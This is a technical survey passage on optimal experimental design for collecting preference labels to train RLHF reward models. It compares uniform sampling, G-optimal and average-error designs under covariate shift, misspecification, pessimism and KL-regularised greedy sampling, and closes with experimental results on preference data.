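A developer who cares about average error can choose the weights that minimise trace(V(π)⁻¹Σ). Statisticians call this an I-optimal or V-optimal design (*Optimal experimental design*, 2024). Choosing the best set of n distinct pairs exactly is NP-hard, according to *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026), but finding the best weights is a convex problem.

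For orthogonal directions of length one there is a simple formula. Let pⱼ be the share of the pool in direction j and πⱼ the share of the labels it receives. The average leverage is Σ pⱼ/πⱼ, and because the πⱼ sum to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ pⱼ/πⱼ ≥ (Σ √pⱼ)²,

with equality when πⱼ is proportional to √pⱼ. The smallest average error is therefore (Σ√pⱼ)²/n. The table compares three ways to spend the labels when 99% of pairs point in one direction and 1% in the other.

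| Method | Share of labels on rare pairs | Average error × n | Largest leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1% | 2.00 | 100 |
| Average-error design | 9.1% | 1.20 | 11 |
| G-optimal design | 50% | 2.00 | 2 |

The average-error design saves 40% of the labels. The G-optimal design saves none by this measure, although it divides the worst-pair variance by 50.

The saving can be larger with more features. *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with one common direction and d − 1 rare ones that each have frequency 1/d². Uniform sampling has an average error of d/n, while the best design stays below 4/n for every d. At d = 100, the errors are 100/n and 3.94/n, which differ by a factor of about 25. The G-optimal design again has an average error of d/n, because it gives each rare direction as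 many labels as the common one.

No design can improve the average error by more than a factor of K/d in any pool. Let μ₁, …, μ_d be the eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹V(π). Their sum is the average of the uniform-sampling leverages, weighted by π, so it is at most K. The leverage under π, averaged over the pool, is the sum of the inverses 1/μⱼ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two sums is at least d², so this average leverage is at least d²/K, compared with d under uniform sampling. The hypercube attains this limit, with a factor of 2 on both measures. In a Gaussian pool of 100,000 pairs with 1,000 features, K/d is about 1.2, so even the design that minimizes average error can save at most about a sixth of the labels.

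Uneven contests change the best weights. *A-optimal Designs under Generalized Linear Models* (Yang, Chen and Yang, 2025) gives a square-root formula for the weights that minimize parameter error when there are as many different pairs as features. Rescaling the features turns average error into parameter error, and the formula then makes πⱼ proportional to √(pⱼ/σ′ⱼ), where σ′ⱼ is the curvature in direction j. If the rare pairs in the table had a reward difference of 3 and the common ones were close contests, the rare pairs' share would rise from 9% to 19%. For log-loss, the curvature cancels in this example, and the weights are again proportional to √pⱼ.

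In most pools, the best design for log-loss depends on θ*. Its criterion compares the curvature-weighted covariances of the pool and the labelled pairs, an idea that *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) traces to work by Zhang and Oles in 2000. Because θ* is unknown, Chaudhuri and colleagues first estimate it from a labelled random sample, then use the estimate to compute the weights for a second sample. A share m^(−1/6) of the m second-stage draws stays uniform, which is about 22% at m = 10,000. They prove that this method reaches the lowest possible excess log-loss for maximum likelihood, to leading order. However, the required size of the first sample grows with the sum of the inverse eigenvalues, so a rare direction can make that sample large.

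### When later comparisons differ from the pool

Suppose later comparisons have a different covariance, Σ′. The average error on them is trace(V(π)⁻¹Σ′)/n, which no longer simplifies to d/n under uniform sampling. For the table's pool, if half of the later pairs are rare instead of 1%, the average error is 50.5/n under uniform sampling, 6.0/n under the design that was best for the original pool, and 2/n under the G-optimal design. If all later pairs were rare, the average error under uniform sampling would be 100/n, which restores the full gap of K/d = 50.

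A G-optimal design is the safest choice when the later distribution is unknown, because it minimises the largest leverage, and the highest average error over all distributions on the pool is the largest leverage divided by n. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states that the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem also covers infinite compact sets, so the upper bound of d/n extends to any later distribution on such a set. A developer who knows the later distribution can do better by replacing Σ with Σ′ in the average-error criterion.

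A better estimator can't remove the error caused by the shift. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studies the trace using curvature-weighted covariances for both distributions. It shows that, for large n, the excess log-loss of maximum likelihood on later data is at most of order trace/n, up to a logarithm, and that no estimator can guarantee less than trace/(50n). Weighting each label by how much more common its pair will be later does not help if the model is well specified. If the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong model weights for the later data.

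One of Ge and colleagues' logistic examples shifts all feature vectors by a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the true reward. The fitted model still has some error along this direction. The trace grows from order d to order d + r², so with 100 features, a shift of 5 makes little difference, while a shift of 30 raises the error roughly tenfold. The theorem for this example requires on the order of d⁴(1 + r⁶) labels, which is at least 100 million for d = 100 before constants, though they acknowledge that this requirement may be higher than necessary.

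### Held-out accuracy

Developers often test a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons left out of training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with ties counting as half. Unlike mean squared error, accuracy depends only on the sign of the predicted reward difference, but both are averages in which each pair has a small weight.

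Suppose a pool of a thousand pairs contains one unusual pair, which a model ranks the wrong way round. If labellers prefer the better response in that pair 73% of the time, the mistake lowers expected accuracy on the pair from 73% to 27%, but lowers accuracy over the pool by only 0.05 percentage points. A test with 2,000 comparisons and an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so it would almost certainly not detect the mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise warns that a model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

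Measured accuracy also depends on where the test pairs come from. If a developer tested the model on held-out pairs from a G-optimal design, half of the test comparisons in this pool would be of the unusual pair, and the same mistake would lower accuracy by 23 points. A fair evaluation of two sampling methods needs one test set for both, drawn from the comparisons on which the developer will use the model.

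## What can cancel or reverse the advantage of a design?

The factor K/d depends on the assumptions that labellers can judge the same pair many times, that all comparisons have similar curvature, and that the reward is linear in the features. Without repeated labels, the advantage of a design shrinks as the budget approaches the size of the pool. Pairs in which one response is strongly favoured, or a nonlinear reward, can make a design worse than uniform sampling. A developer who only needs to know which response in each pair is better may gain little from a G-optimal design even when all the assumptions hold.

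### One label per pair

With a budget of 2,000, the optimal design for the pool with one unusual pair asks labellers to judge that pair 1,000 times. Suppose instead that each pair can receive at most one label. The information from n labels is the sum of σ′(z·θ*)zzᵀ over the labelled pairs. Each further pair adds information in some directions and removes none, so no selection provides more information than labelling the whole pool. That total is N times H, the curvature-weighted covariance of the pool. For any pair z and any choice of n pairs, the large-sample variance is therefore at least

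zᵀH⁻¹z / N.

Under uniform sampling, the variance for a pair z is about zᵀH⁻¹z / n, so a design can lower it by a factor of at most N/n. This limit also holds for comparisons where one option is strongly favored, because H includes the curvature. Averaging over the pool gives the same limit for average error.

For close contests, the gain for the worst pair is at most the smaller of K/d and N/n. In a pool of 100,000 pairs where 99% point in one direction and 1% in the other, K/d is 50. The optimal design gives half its labels to the 1,000 rare pairs, which is possible without repeats up to a budget of 2,000. Any further labels have to go to common pairs.

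| Labels (n) | N/n | Reduction in worst-pair variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 2 |

These figures assume that the random draw matches the pool's proportions. A random draw can also miss a rare pair that a design would include, but a single label on that pair helps only a little. In the pool of a thousand pairs with one unusual pair, suppose the unusual pair has a reward difference of 1 and the budget is 100 labels. A design without repeats labels the pair once, and that label favours the better response 73% of the time. Uniform sampling usually misses the pair, and the choice is then a guess, so it picks the better response about 52% of the time. With repeats, the design would collect 50 labels on the pair, and the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

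*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee that holds when each prompt gets at most one label. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. If the features are fixed, DPO is also a logistic regression on z, with a known offset that depends on the original language model. The paper's algorithm, ADPO, refits θ before each label, then picks the unlabelled pair that most increases the determinant of the information matrix.

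The guarantee requires a pool diverse enough that, in every round, no pair, including those already labelled, is more than c times as informative as the pair ADPO picks. If pairs can be repeated, c is 1. Under this diversity condition, the variance for every pair is at most of order cd/n, ignoring logarithms and curvature constants. For constant c, the largest error in the log-odds is of order d√(log(1/δ)/n). As with the bounds for reward models, Kveton and colleagues note that covering only a finite list of N pairs would replace d with √(d log N).

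The pool with one unusual pair does not meet this condition for any fixed c. After ADPO labels the unusual pair, only common pairs remain. If the matrix starts with about one label's worth of information in each direction, then by the end a second label on the unusual pair would be worth roughly n/2 times as much as another label on a common pair. So c grows in proportion to n, and the bound cd/n stops shrinking. The guarantee is useful only if every rare direction appears in enough different pairs.

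ADPO also needs a shortcut for large pools. Kveton and colleagues' implementation searches a random 256 unlabelled pairs in each round instead of all of them. With 100,000 pairs and 1,000 labels, a given rare pair has about a 92% chance of appearing in at least one search, compared with a 1% chance of being selected under uniform sampling.

### Labels that are nearly certain

A G-optimal design computed from the features alone favours pairs with long difference vectors. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) describes how the design only uses vectors on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid that is centred on the origin and contains every vector in the pool. In a preference dataset, these vectors could come from pairs of a careful answer and gibberish, on which almost all labellers would agree.

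With a single feature, one label on pair z provides information z²σ′(zθ*). Lengthening z increases the first factor but eventually makes the second fall much faster. Writing u for |zθ*| and setting the derivative to zero gives

u · tanh(u/2) = 2,

so the information peaks at u ≈ 2.4, where about 92% of labellers prefer the better response. The table shows the case θ* = 1.

| z | Labellers who prefer the better response | Information if treated as a close contest (z²/4) | Actual information |
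|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 6.25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 25 | 0.0045 |

One label on a pair with z = 2 is therefore worth about 93 labels on a pair with z = 10.

Suppose half the pairs in a pool have z = 2 and half have z = 10. The G-optimal design puts every label on the longer pairs and needs about 47 times as many labels as uniform sampling, which puts half its labels on the shorter, informative pairs. Going by K/d, the design should need only about half as many labels as uniform sampling. With 1,000 labels, the design also has a 96% chance that all its labels favour the same response, in which case no finite estimate exists.

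Theoretical papers often rule this case out by assumption. If z and θ* both have length at most 1, no reward difference exceeds 1. Over that range, a longer vector along θ* always provides more information, and the curvature varies by only about 27%. Scheid and colleagues allow differences of up to 2, which is still below the peak. Rescaling the features leaves the reward differences unchanged, so these limits restrict how strongly labellers can agree. A limit of 1 means that at most 73% of labellers prefer the better response in any pair, and a limit of 2 means at most 88%.

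A theorem can allow larger reward differences, but its error bound then includes the lowest curvature as a constant. The inverse of this curvature is about 22,000 at a difference of 10. The bound is still of order d/n, and the bound for uniform sampling includes the same constant, so comparing the two bounds would not show that the design is worse.

The remedy is to include the curvature in the design. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) maximises the determinant of the curvature-weighted matrix, and notes that a design based on the sum of zzᵀ alone may not be optimal. The curvature depends on θ*, so Liu, Shi and Sun use estimates, as do Kveton and colleagues. Applied to the pool with z = 2 and z = 10, ADPO would first pick a long pair (z = 10), because θ̂ = 0 gives both responses in every pair the same predicted chance of winning.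 If the label favours the better response and θ is limited to a length of one, the new estimate is θ̂ = 1, and ADPO switches to the shorter pairs (z = 2). One label corrects the design in this example, but with many features the estimates may stay poor for longer.

### A reward that is not linear

Suppose the only feature is length in pages. In 999 of a thousand pairs, the first response is one page longer and labellers like the extra detail, so the true reward difference is 1. In the last pair, the first response is ten pages longer and labellers find it tedious, so the difference is −5. No linear function of length gives both differences.

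The G-optimal design puts all its labels on the last pair because that pair has the longest vector. Even with unlimited labels, which remove any error from noise, its estimate is θ̂ = −0.5, which fits the last pair exactly but ranks the other 999 pairs incorrectly. Uniform sampling gives θ̂ ≈ 0.95, which ranks those 999 pairs correctly and the last one incorrectly.

The same reversal occurs in simulations of ordinary regression. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman et al., 2022) fits models to data generated from a quadratic curve. When the model can represent the curve, adaptive designs reduce the error faster than random sampling, and both reach the same final error. When the model is a straight line, adaptive designs give worse predictions than random sampling.

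A design can also make it impossible to tell from the data that the reward is not linear. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2021) gives the example of fitting a straight line on the interval from −1 to 1, where the optimal design takes half its measurements at each end. A line can pass through the averages at both ends whatever they are, so the data cannot show whether the true relationship is curved. Similarly, if a design uses only d different pairs, a reward model with d weights can match the observed preference rates on all of them, whether or not the reward is linear.

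How much harm a wrong model does depends on how one measures error. Suppose the true reward difference for every pair is within η of some linear function z·θ. Lattimore and colleagues study regression with numerical labels and prove a bound on how far the fit can be from the truth. Writing Δ(a) for the model error on pair a, the fitted difference for pair z deviates from z·θ by

Σ π(a) Δ(a) zᵀV(π)⁻¹a,

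where the sum runs over the pool. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most η times the square root of the leverage of z. An exact G-optimal design therefore limits the error on every pair to η(1 + √d), apart from noise. With η = 0.1 and 100 features, the limit is 1.1, so the fit can magnify a small model error about elevenfold.

Uniform sampling does not avoid this amplification. The same proof gives a bound of η(1 + √K) for uniform sampling, which is 10.1 when η is 0.1 and K is 10,000. Lattimore and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can do much better than order η√d without examining a very large number of candidates. In some pools with 1,000 features, finding a candidate within 2η of the best takes at least about 18 trillion queries, even without noise.

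Uniform sampling has the advantage for average error. Its fit approaches the linear function with the smallest average squared error over the pool, so the model error contributes at most η² to that average. Lattimore and colleagues put the total at order d/n + η², without a factor of d on η². Under a G-optimal design, the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument only bounds the root-mean-square error by η(1 + √d). In the example with page lengths, the design is much worse on average, even though its largest error is 1.5 and uniform sampling's is about 14.5.

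Amortila and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of magnification "misspecification amplification". Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, bound the average squared error by a product whose first factor is the largest ratio of a pair's share of the later data to its share of the labels. The bound gives no guarantee if a design leaves some pairs without labels, as most optimal designs do. Tang and colleagues show that the estimation error can partly offset the model error, so an unrepresentative sample is not always harmful. They propose a rule for finding samples where this offset occurs.

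### Importance weighting and its cost

The usual remedy is importance weighting, which *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The developer multiplies each label's loss by the ratio of the pair's share of the pool to its share of the labels. The weighted loss then has the same expected value as the loss over the whole pool, so the estimate approaches the same θ as under uniform sampling.

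Weighting cannot correct for pairs that the design never labels. Drawing half the labels from the design and half uniformly solves this, and it keeps every weight to at most 2 and the largest leverage to at most 2d. The fit still needs the weights. In the page-length example, an unweighted fit to the mixture gives θ̂ ≈ −0.32, which still ranks the typical pairs wrongly. With weights, the estimate returns to 0.95.

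If the model is correct, importance weighting may waste the design's advantage. Ignoring curvature, the variance for the longest pair in that pool is 91/n under uniform sampling and 1/n under the design. With the weighted mixture it is 165/n, because the importance weights give the labels on that pair almost no influence. In the pool where only the unusual pair provides information about the model's second weight, importance weighting loses none of this advantage, because all labels that determine a given model weight count equally. The loss therefore depends on whether the rare pairs provide information that the common pairs do not.

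Leverage-score sampling already includes such weights, and its guarantee for linear regression does not require a correct model. Gajjar and colleagues state that O(d log d + d/s) labels are enough to bring the squared loss over the pool within a factor 1 + s of the best linear fit, however the labels relate to the features. Chen and Price reduce this to O(d/s). The pairs must be selected at random. No deterministic choice based on the features gives this guarantee with far fewer labels than the pool has points, because the largest deviations from the model could lie exactly on the chosen pairs. A design that a developer rounds to a fixed list has the same problem. *Agnostic Active Learning of Single Index Models with Linear Sample Complexity* (2024) uses the same sampling and weights for models that apply a nonlinear function to the linear prediction.

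### Getting every preference the right way round

The earlier pool of 100 pairs with one near tie is a case of an example from Zhao and Jun, whose goal is to find the sign of z·θ* for every pair. In general, the example has d pairs and

θ* = (1, …, 1, ε), with ε between 0 and 1/4.

The uncertainty-based rule from Das and colleagues, which Zhao and Jun treat as a G-optimal method, keeps the product of curvature and label count about equal across pairs. The near tie has less than twice the curvature of the other pairs, so the rule spreads its labels almost evenly. The near tie gets slightly fewer labels because each one is more informative about the size of the difference.

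The near tie needs on the order of 1/ε² labels and each other pair a constant number, so an almost even split takes a total of order d/ε². Zhao and Jun's greedy rule instead picks the pair with the largest value of

width of its confidence interval on one side − |z·θ̂|.

This value becomes negative once the interval excludes zero, and the rule then selects pairs whose sign is still uncertain. The total is then of order d + 1/ε², up to logarithms. The reduction is roughly a factor of d/(1 + dε²), which approaches d as the near tie gets closer.

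These two rates are upper bounds, so they do not prove a gap on their own. Zhao and Jun's lower bound provides part of the missing proof. It applies to any method that, for every θ* without exact ties, finds all signs with probability at least 1 − δ. The labels must provide enough information to rule out every alternative θ that reverses a sign, which means that for each one, the expected KL divergence of the labels, summed over pairs, must be at least log(1/(2.4δ)).

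In the example, the alternative that reverses only the near tie affects no other pair, and each label on the near tie contributes at most about ε²/8. For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the near tie therefore needs at least about 1,700 labels on average, and an even split needs at least 170,000 in total. The lower bound for methods that can divide the labels freely is about 3,600. So the near-uniform rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, and an ideal allocation could use about 47 times fewer.

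It is less certain whether a practical method can achieve this. The greedy rule's analysis applies Jun and colleagues' confidence bound, which does not cover adaptive choices. Zhao and Jun's other algorithm avoids this problem by collecting fresh labels at the end. Its leading term matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the largest reward difference. However, it begins with a warm-up phase that uses a G-optimal design, and with the theorem's constants, this phase alone takes more than 200 million labels in the example.

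The value of ranking near ties correctly is also debatable. When two responses differ by 0.1 in reward, labellers prefer the better one only 52.5% of the time, and choosing the worse one loses 0.1 units of reward. Using many labels on near ties makes sense if a developer wants correct rankings everywhere, but not if they care about the size of mistakes.

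## What happens to the gap when the learned reward is used to choose responses?

A reward error does harm only if it changes which responses the language model gives, so how much the factor K/d matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. If the model always gives the top-scoring response, an error on a rare pair can still lead it to give a worse response to a few prompts. If training also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the loss behaves like average error and the gap mostly disappears, but the guarantees for this case are only useful when training holds the model strongly to that behaviour.

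### From reward error to lost reward

For a given prompt, let a* be the feature vector of the best response and â that of the response with the highest estimated reward. Since θ̂ scores â at least as high as a*, θ̂·(a* − â) is at most zero. Scheid and colleagues use this to bound the lost reward:

θ*·(a* − â) ≤ (θ* − θ̂)·(a* − â).

The right-hand side is the error in a single predicted difference, and errors in other directions do not add to it. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and −5, and the model estimates 1, 0 and −1. The worst-pair error is 4, but the model still chooses the best response.

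The developer does not know in advance which response the learned reward might wrongly rank first, so a guarantee has to cover every pair of responses, and the bound again depends on the largest leverage, K. Because the loss is an unsquared error, an optimal design reduces this bound by a factor of √(K/d).

Comparing the best responses with worse ones is sometimes a better way to find the winner than comparing them with each other. In an example from Scheid and colleagues, two optimal responses lie close together in feature space, so comparing them reveals little. Comparing one of them with a distant, worse response is more informative, and showing labellers a bad response does no harm.

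### A case where more labels do not help

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which choosing the top-scoring response fails however many labels the developer collects. There is one prompt with four responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1). (The original has a third feature, which is zero for every response.)

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
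| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the n labels, n − 1 compare a₁ with a₂, and only the one comparing a₂ with a₃ provides information about the first weight. The labeller prefers a₂ to a₃ with probability 27%, even though a₃ is better. When this happens, the maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is almost always positive, so the model chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. For large n, it is about 0.27.

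The example doesn't show that uniform sampling fails forever on a fixed pool, because the second comparison's share of labels in the example is 1/n, which shrinks as the budget grows. In a fixed pool, each pair keeps its share. A G-optimal design would give each of the two comparisons half the labels. With this design and 100 labels, the expected loss would be about 0.04, nearly all from confusing a₃ with a₄, which differ by only 0.1.

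### Pessimism and the coverage of one direction

Zhu and colleagues keep the same labels and change how the model chooses. Their pessimistic rule considers every θ that the bound in the covariance norm allows, and scores each response by the lowest reward that any of them gives it, relative to a reference vector v. For a response with features φ, the score is

θ̂·(φ − v) − f √( (φ − v)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(φ − v) ),

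where f is the bound on the error's length in the covariance norm. The rule picks the response with the highest score. With many prompts, it scores whole policies by their average features.

The guarantee follows from two facts. If θ* is among the allowed weights, no response scores above its true value relative to v. The chosen response also scores at least as high as the best one. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best response's true value and its score. With w = a* − v, averaged over prompts, this gives

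loss ≤ 2C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ) × √(wᵀΣ̂⁻¹w)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The last factor is the square root of one leverage. If it stays bounded, the loss falls as √((d + log(1/δ))/n), even if other directions have enormous leverages and λmin is close to zero.

In the four-response example with v = 0, the leverages of a₁ and a₂ grow in proportion to n. This cancels the decrease in f, so their penalty does not shrink as n grows. The rule therefore chooses a₃ or a₄ and loses at most 0.1. With the earlier constants for the covariance-norm bound, it needs more than 100,000 labels before it can choose a₄, the best response, over a₃.

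The result depends heavily on the reference v. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data. In their example this is a₂, the worst response, which appears in every comparison. With v = a₂, the large penalty falls on a₃ and a₄, and the rule picks a₁ or a₂ for every n. The theorem still holds, but its bound no longer shrinks because w now has a leverage of about n. Pessimism protects the developer only relative to the reference, so the reference should be a response already known to be acceptable.

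Pessimism also cannot identify a good response in a direction that the labels barely cover. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem in which √(wᵀΣ̂⁻¹w) is at most Λ. In the proof, the best response to each prompt may be one that appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons, and only labels on that response can show whether it is the best.

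If the unusual pair in the pool of a thousand decides which response is best, the optimal design still reduces the unsquared error by a factor of 22 when pessimism is used. Pessimism substitutes for better data when the best response lies in a well-covered direction, but not when the best response is the rare case.

### When prompts arrive one at a time

With a design for the whole pool, the developer can send labellers back to an important prompt many times. Scheid and colleagues also study a setting where this is impossible because prompts arrive in sequence, and the developer can only choose which two responses to compare for each one.

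Their two-dimensional counterexample resembles the pool with one unusual pair. The first n − 1 prompts each have the responses (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the last has (0, 1) and (0, −1). The true weights are either (0, 1) or (0, −1), so only the single label for the last prompt is informative. The rewards of that prompt's two responses differ by 2, so the label is wrong 12% of the time.

No rule can do better than following the label. Choosing the wrong response loses 2, so the expected loss on the last prompt is about 0.24 for any n. This also applies to the common rule of always comparing the two responses whose difference is most uncertain. If the developer knew all the prompts beforehand and could repeat them, an optimal design would make the loss approach zero as n grew.

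As in the lower bound of Das and colleagues, one prompt causes the whole loss, which is only 0.24/n when averaged over the n prompts. The sequence of prompts is also adversarial, since it contains the decisive prompt exactly once, however long it is. If prompts were drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a direction found in a share p of them would receive up to about np labels, and the error would eventually fall.

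Even then, choosing the response pair can only improve the comparison within each prompt. In the hypercube pool, for example, comparing opposite corners halves the variance. The very large factors in earlier examples require choosing the prompts too, because the choice of response pair can't make a rare prompt more common.

### On-policy learning and a two-stage design

In on-policy learning, the developer updates the language model after each batch of labels and uses the updated model to generate the next batch of responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses this for policies that are linear in fixed features. The target policy is the one the developer would train if they knew the true reward. The paper defines coverage as the smallest C for which the target policy's feature covariance is at most C times the sampling policy's in every direction.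 A large C means that, in some direction, the target policy's responses vary much more than the sampled responses.

In the worst case, a method that only uses comparisons from the initial policy needs on the order of C/ε² labels to bring the distance between the estimated and true weights down to ε. On-policy training needs about log(R/ε) batches, each with on the order of R²/ε² or C labels, whichever is larger, where R limits the length of the weight vector. For example, if C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, then ignoring constants, on-policy training needs about 10,000 labels in four batches, while the method that only uses the initial policy needs 100,000. The first batch has to be large enough to overcome the poor coverage, but the updated policy is closer to the target, so each later batch is more informative.

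The on-policy bound still contains the inverse of a minimum eigenvalue, now that of the target policy's covariance. To remove both this eigenvalue and C, the paper adds an optimal design, which it builds in two stages:

1. For each prompt, choose probabilities for the responses that minimise the largest leverage, with features measured from their mean under those probabilities. The smallest possible value is d. This is the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem with a constant feature added, which raises every leverage by one and the number of features by one.
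2. Compute a second G-optimal design over all prompts and responses, using the centred features. Keep only the share of labels it gives each prompt, and combine these shares with the response probabilities from the first stage.

The largest leverage under the combined design is at most d². A design over pairs would reduce it to d, but here the two responses to each prompt are drawn independently from the same distribution. It is an open question whether better prompt shares could always reduce the largest leverage to order d.

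Training then takes two rounds. In each, half the comparisons come from the design and half from the current policy on ordinary prompts. The design makes the first estimate accurate enough for the updated policy to cover the target policy well, and the second round reduces the error on the target policy's responses. For bounded rewards, the number of labels is of order dR²/ε², up to logarithms, with no factor of C or the minimum eigenvalue. Here ε is now the root-mean-square error over the target policy's responses.

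The theorem only covers ε up to about 1/d. With d = 100 and R = 5, even the largest such ε requires about 25 million labels, ignoring constant factors. The developer must also be able to choose the prompts for half the data and solve a separate design problem for every prompt.

### Greedy sampling under KL regularisation

RLHF usually trains a model to maximise the expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the model before RLHF, rather than to give only the top-scoring response. A small η keeps the model close to the reference. For an estimated reward r̂, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(ηr̂) and rescales the results to add up to one.

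Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that under this objective the developer can use the current reward estimate without adding an exploration bonus, which would raise the scores of uncertain responses so that the model tries them more often. For each new prompt, their method compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, then refits the reward. The total loss over n rounds grows only as log n, compared with √n in standard problems without the KL term.

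If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each response a probability between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. The model therefore keeps producing a variety of responses, and no candidate policy depends heavily on responses that the reference almost never gives. The loss is proportional to the average squared error in the reward, whereas a model that always gives the top response can lose as much as the unsquared error.

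For this reason, the gap between uniform sampling and a G-optimal design largely disappears. Suppose each pair in the pool of a thousand contains the only two responses to its prompt, the reference policy produces both equally often, and each is about equally likely to win the comparison. For large n, the loss is about η/8 times the average squared error. That error is 8/n under either method, so the loss is about η/n for both. A design that minimises the average error would cut this loss by nearly half, which is much less than the 500-fold reduction possible in worst-pair variance.

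Wu and colleagues also prove a result for labels collected in advance. If the comparisons come from the reference policy and M is the number of candidate reward functions,

6η e^(2η+1) log(M/δ) / ε

labels are enough for a loss of at most ε. With log(M/δ) = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is about 240,000 labels for η = 1 and 3.6 billion for η = 5. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the M candidates, and the loss is an average over prompts that includes the KL term. A developer who worries about one rare, dangerous request gets little assurance from it.

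*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the fast rate to other strongly convex penalties, but its bound includes the inverse of a coverage constant that, like λmin, can be small.

The online bound of Wu and colleagues also contains the eluder dimension, which measures how many successive pairs can each provide information that earlier pairs did not. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes the eluder dimension and obtains a total loss of order η e^(2η) log n log(Mn/δ). The probabilities that any two candidate policies assign to a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η), so old data always cover the current policy to some extent.

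Adding an exploration bonus replaces e^(2η) log n in the bound with the eluder dimension. If that dimension is 100 and there are 10,000 rounds, greedy sampling has the better bound only up to η ≈ 1.2, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues saw the same reversal in a small simulation with three prompts and three responses, in which the learner observed numerical rewards. Greedy sampling lost less for small and moderate η, but the bonus eventually did better as η increased towards 2,000.

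Developers often use regularisation that is much too weak for these bounds to be useful. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, the usual weight on the KL term is between 0.01 and 0.1, so η is between 10 and 100. For rewards between 0 and 1, this makes e^(2η) at least 485 million. Greedy sampling may still work well at these settings, but the theorems do not show it.

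The same paper cites proofs that a learner starting from the initial policy sometimes needs exponential resources, because that policy may almost never produce the best response. A design can give such a response a large share of the labels, but only if someone has already written or generated it.

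## What have experiments comparing designs with random selection found?

In most published tests with fixed features, rules based on optimal design do at least as well as random selection. These tests mainly measure average accuracy, where theory predicts a small gain, and only one measures worst-pair error. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from active selection in online training of language models, although the rule it tested is not an optimal design.

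Few of the studies compute a true optimal design. Most use a greedy rule that adds one pair at a time, always the one that most increases the determinant of the information matrix.

### Accuracy on preference data

Zhao and Jun use Anthropic HH, a public dataset in which people compared an AI assistant's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. A frozen Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters supplies the features, so the experiment trains only the reward weights. In each round, a method picks 50 pairs, gets their recorded labels and refits the weights. The results are averages over 50 runs, each with a new random split into training and test pairs.

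The greedy D-optimal rule does well early but improves little after that. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with predicted reward differences closest to zero, starts slowly and catches up later. Zhao and Jun's own greedy rule combines the two criteria and has the highest accuracy overall. Zhao and Jun show the accuracies as curves and do not say how many labels each method saves over random selection.

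They attribute the flattening to D-optimal selection ignoring the labels it collects. This explanation is uncertain, because their formula for the rule includes the curvature at the current estimate, which depends on the labels. Another possible cause is that a linear reward does not fit the human labels, which can harm a design more than it harms random selection.

Zhao and Jun also test how well the reward models choose responses. A Qwen2.5 model generates eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, the reward model picks one, and two other reward models score the choice. Zhao and Jun calculate each method's gain over picking a response at random, then report the percentage by which their rule's gain exceeds each alternative's. On average, their rule beats all five alternatives, including random selection of training pairs, at all three label budgets, but some of the confidence intervals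 include zero. The improvement is largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal selection.

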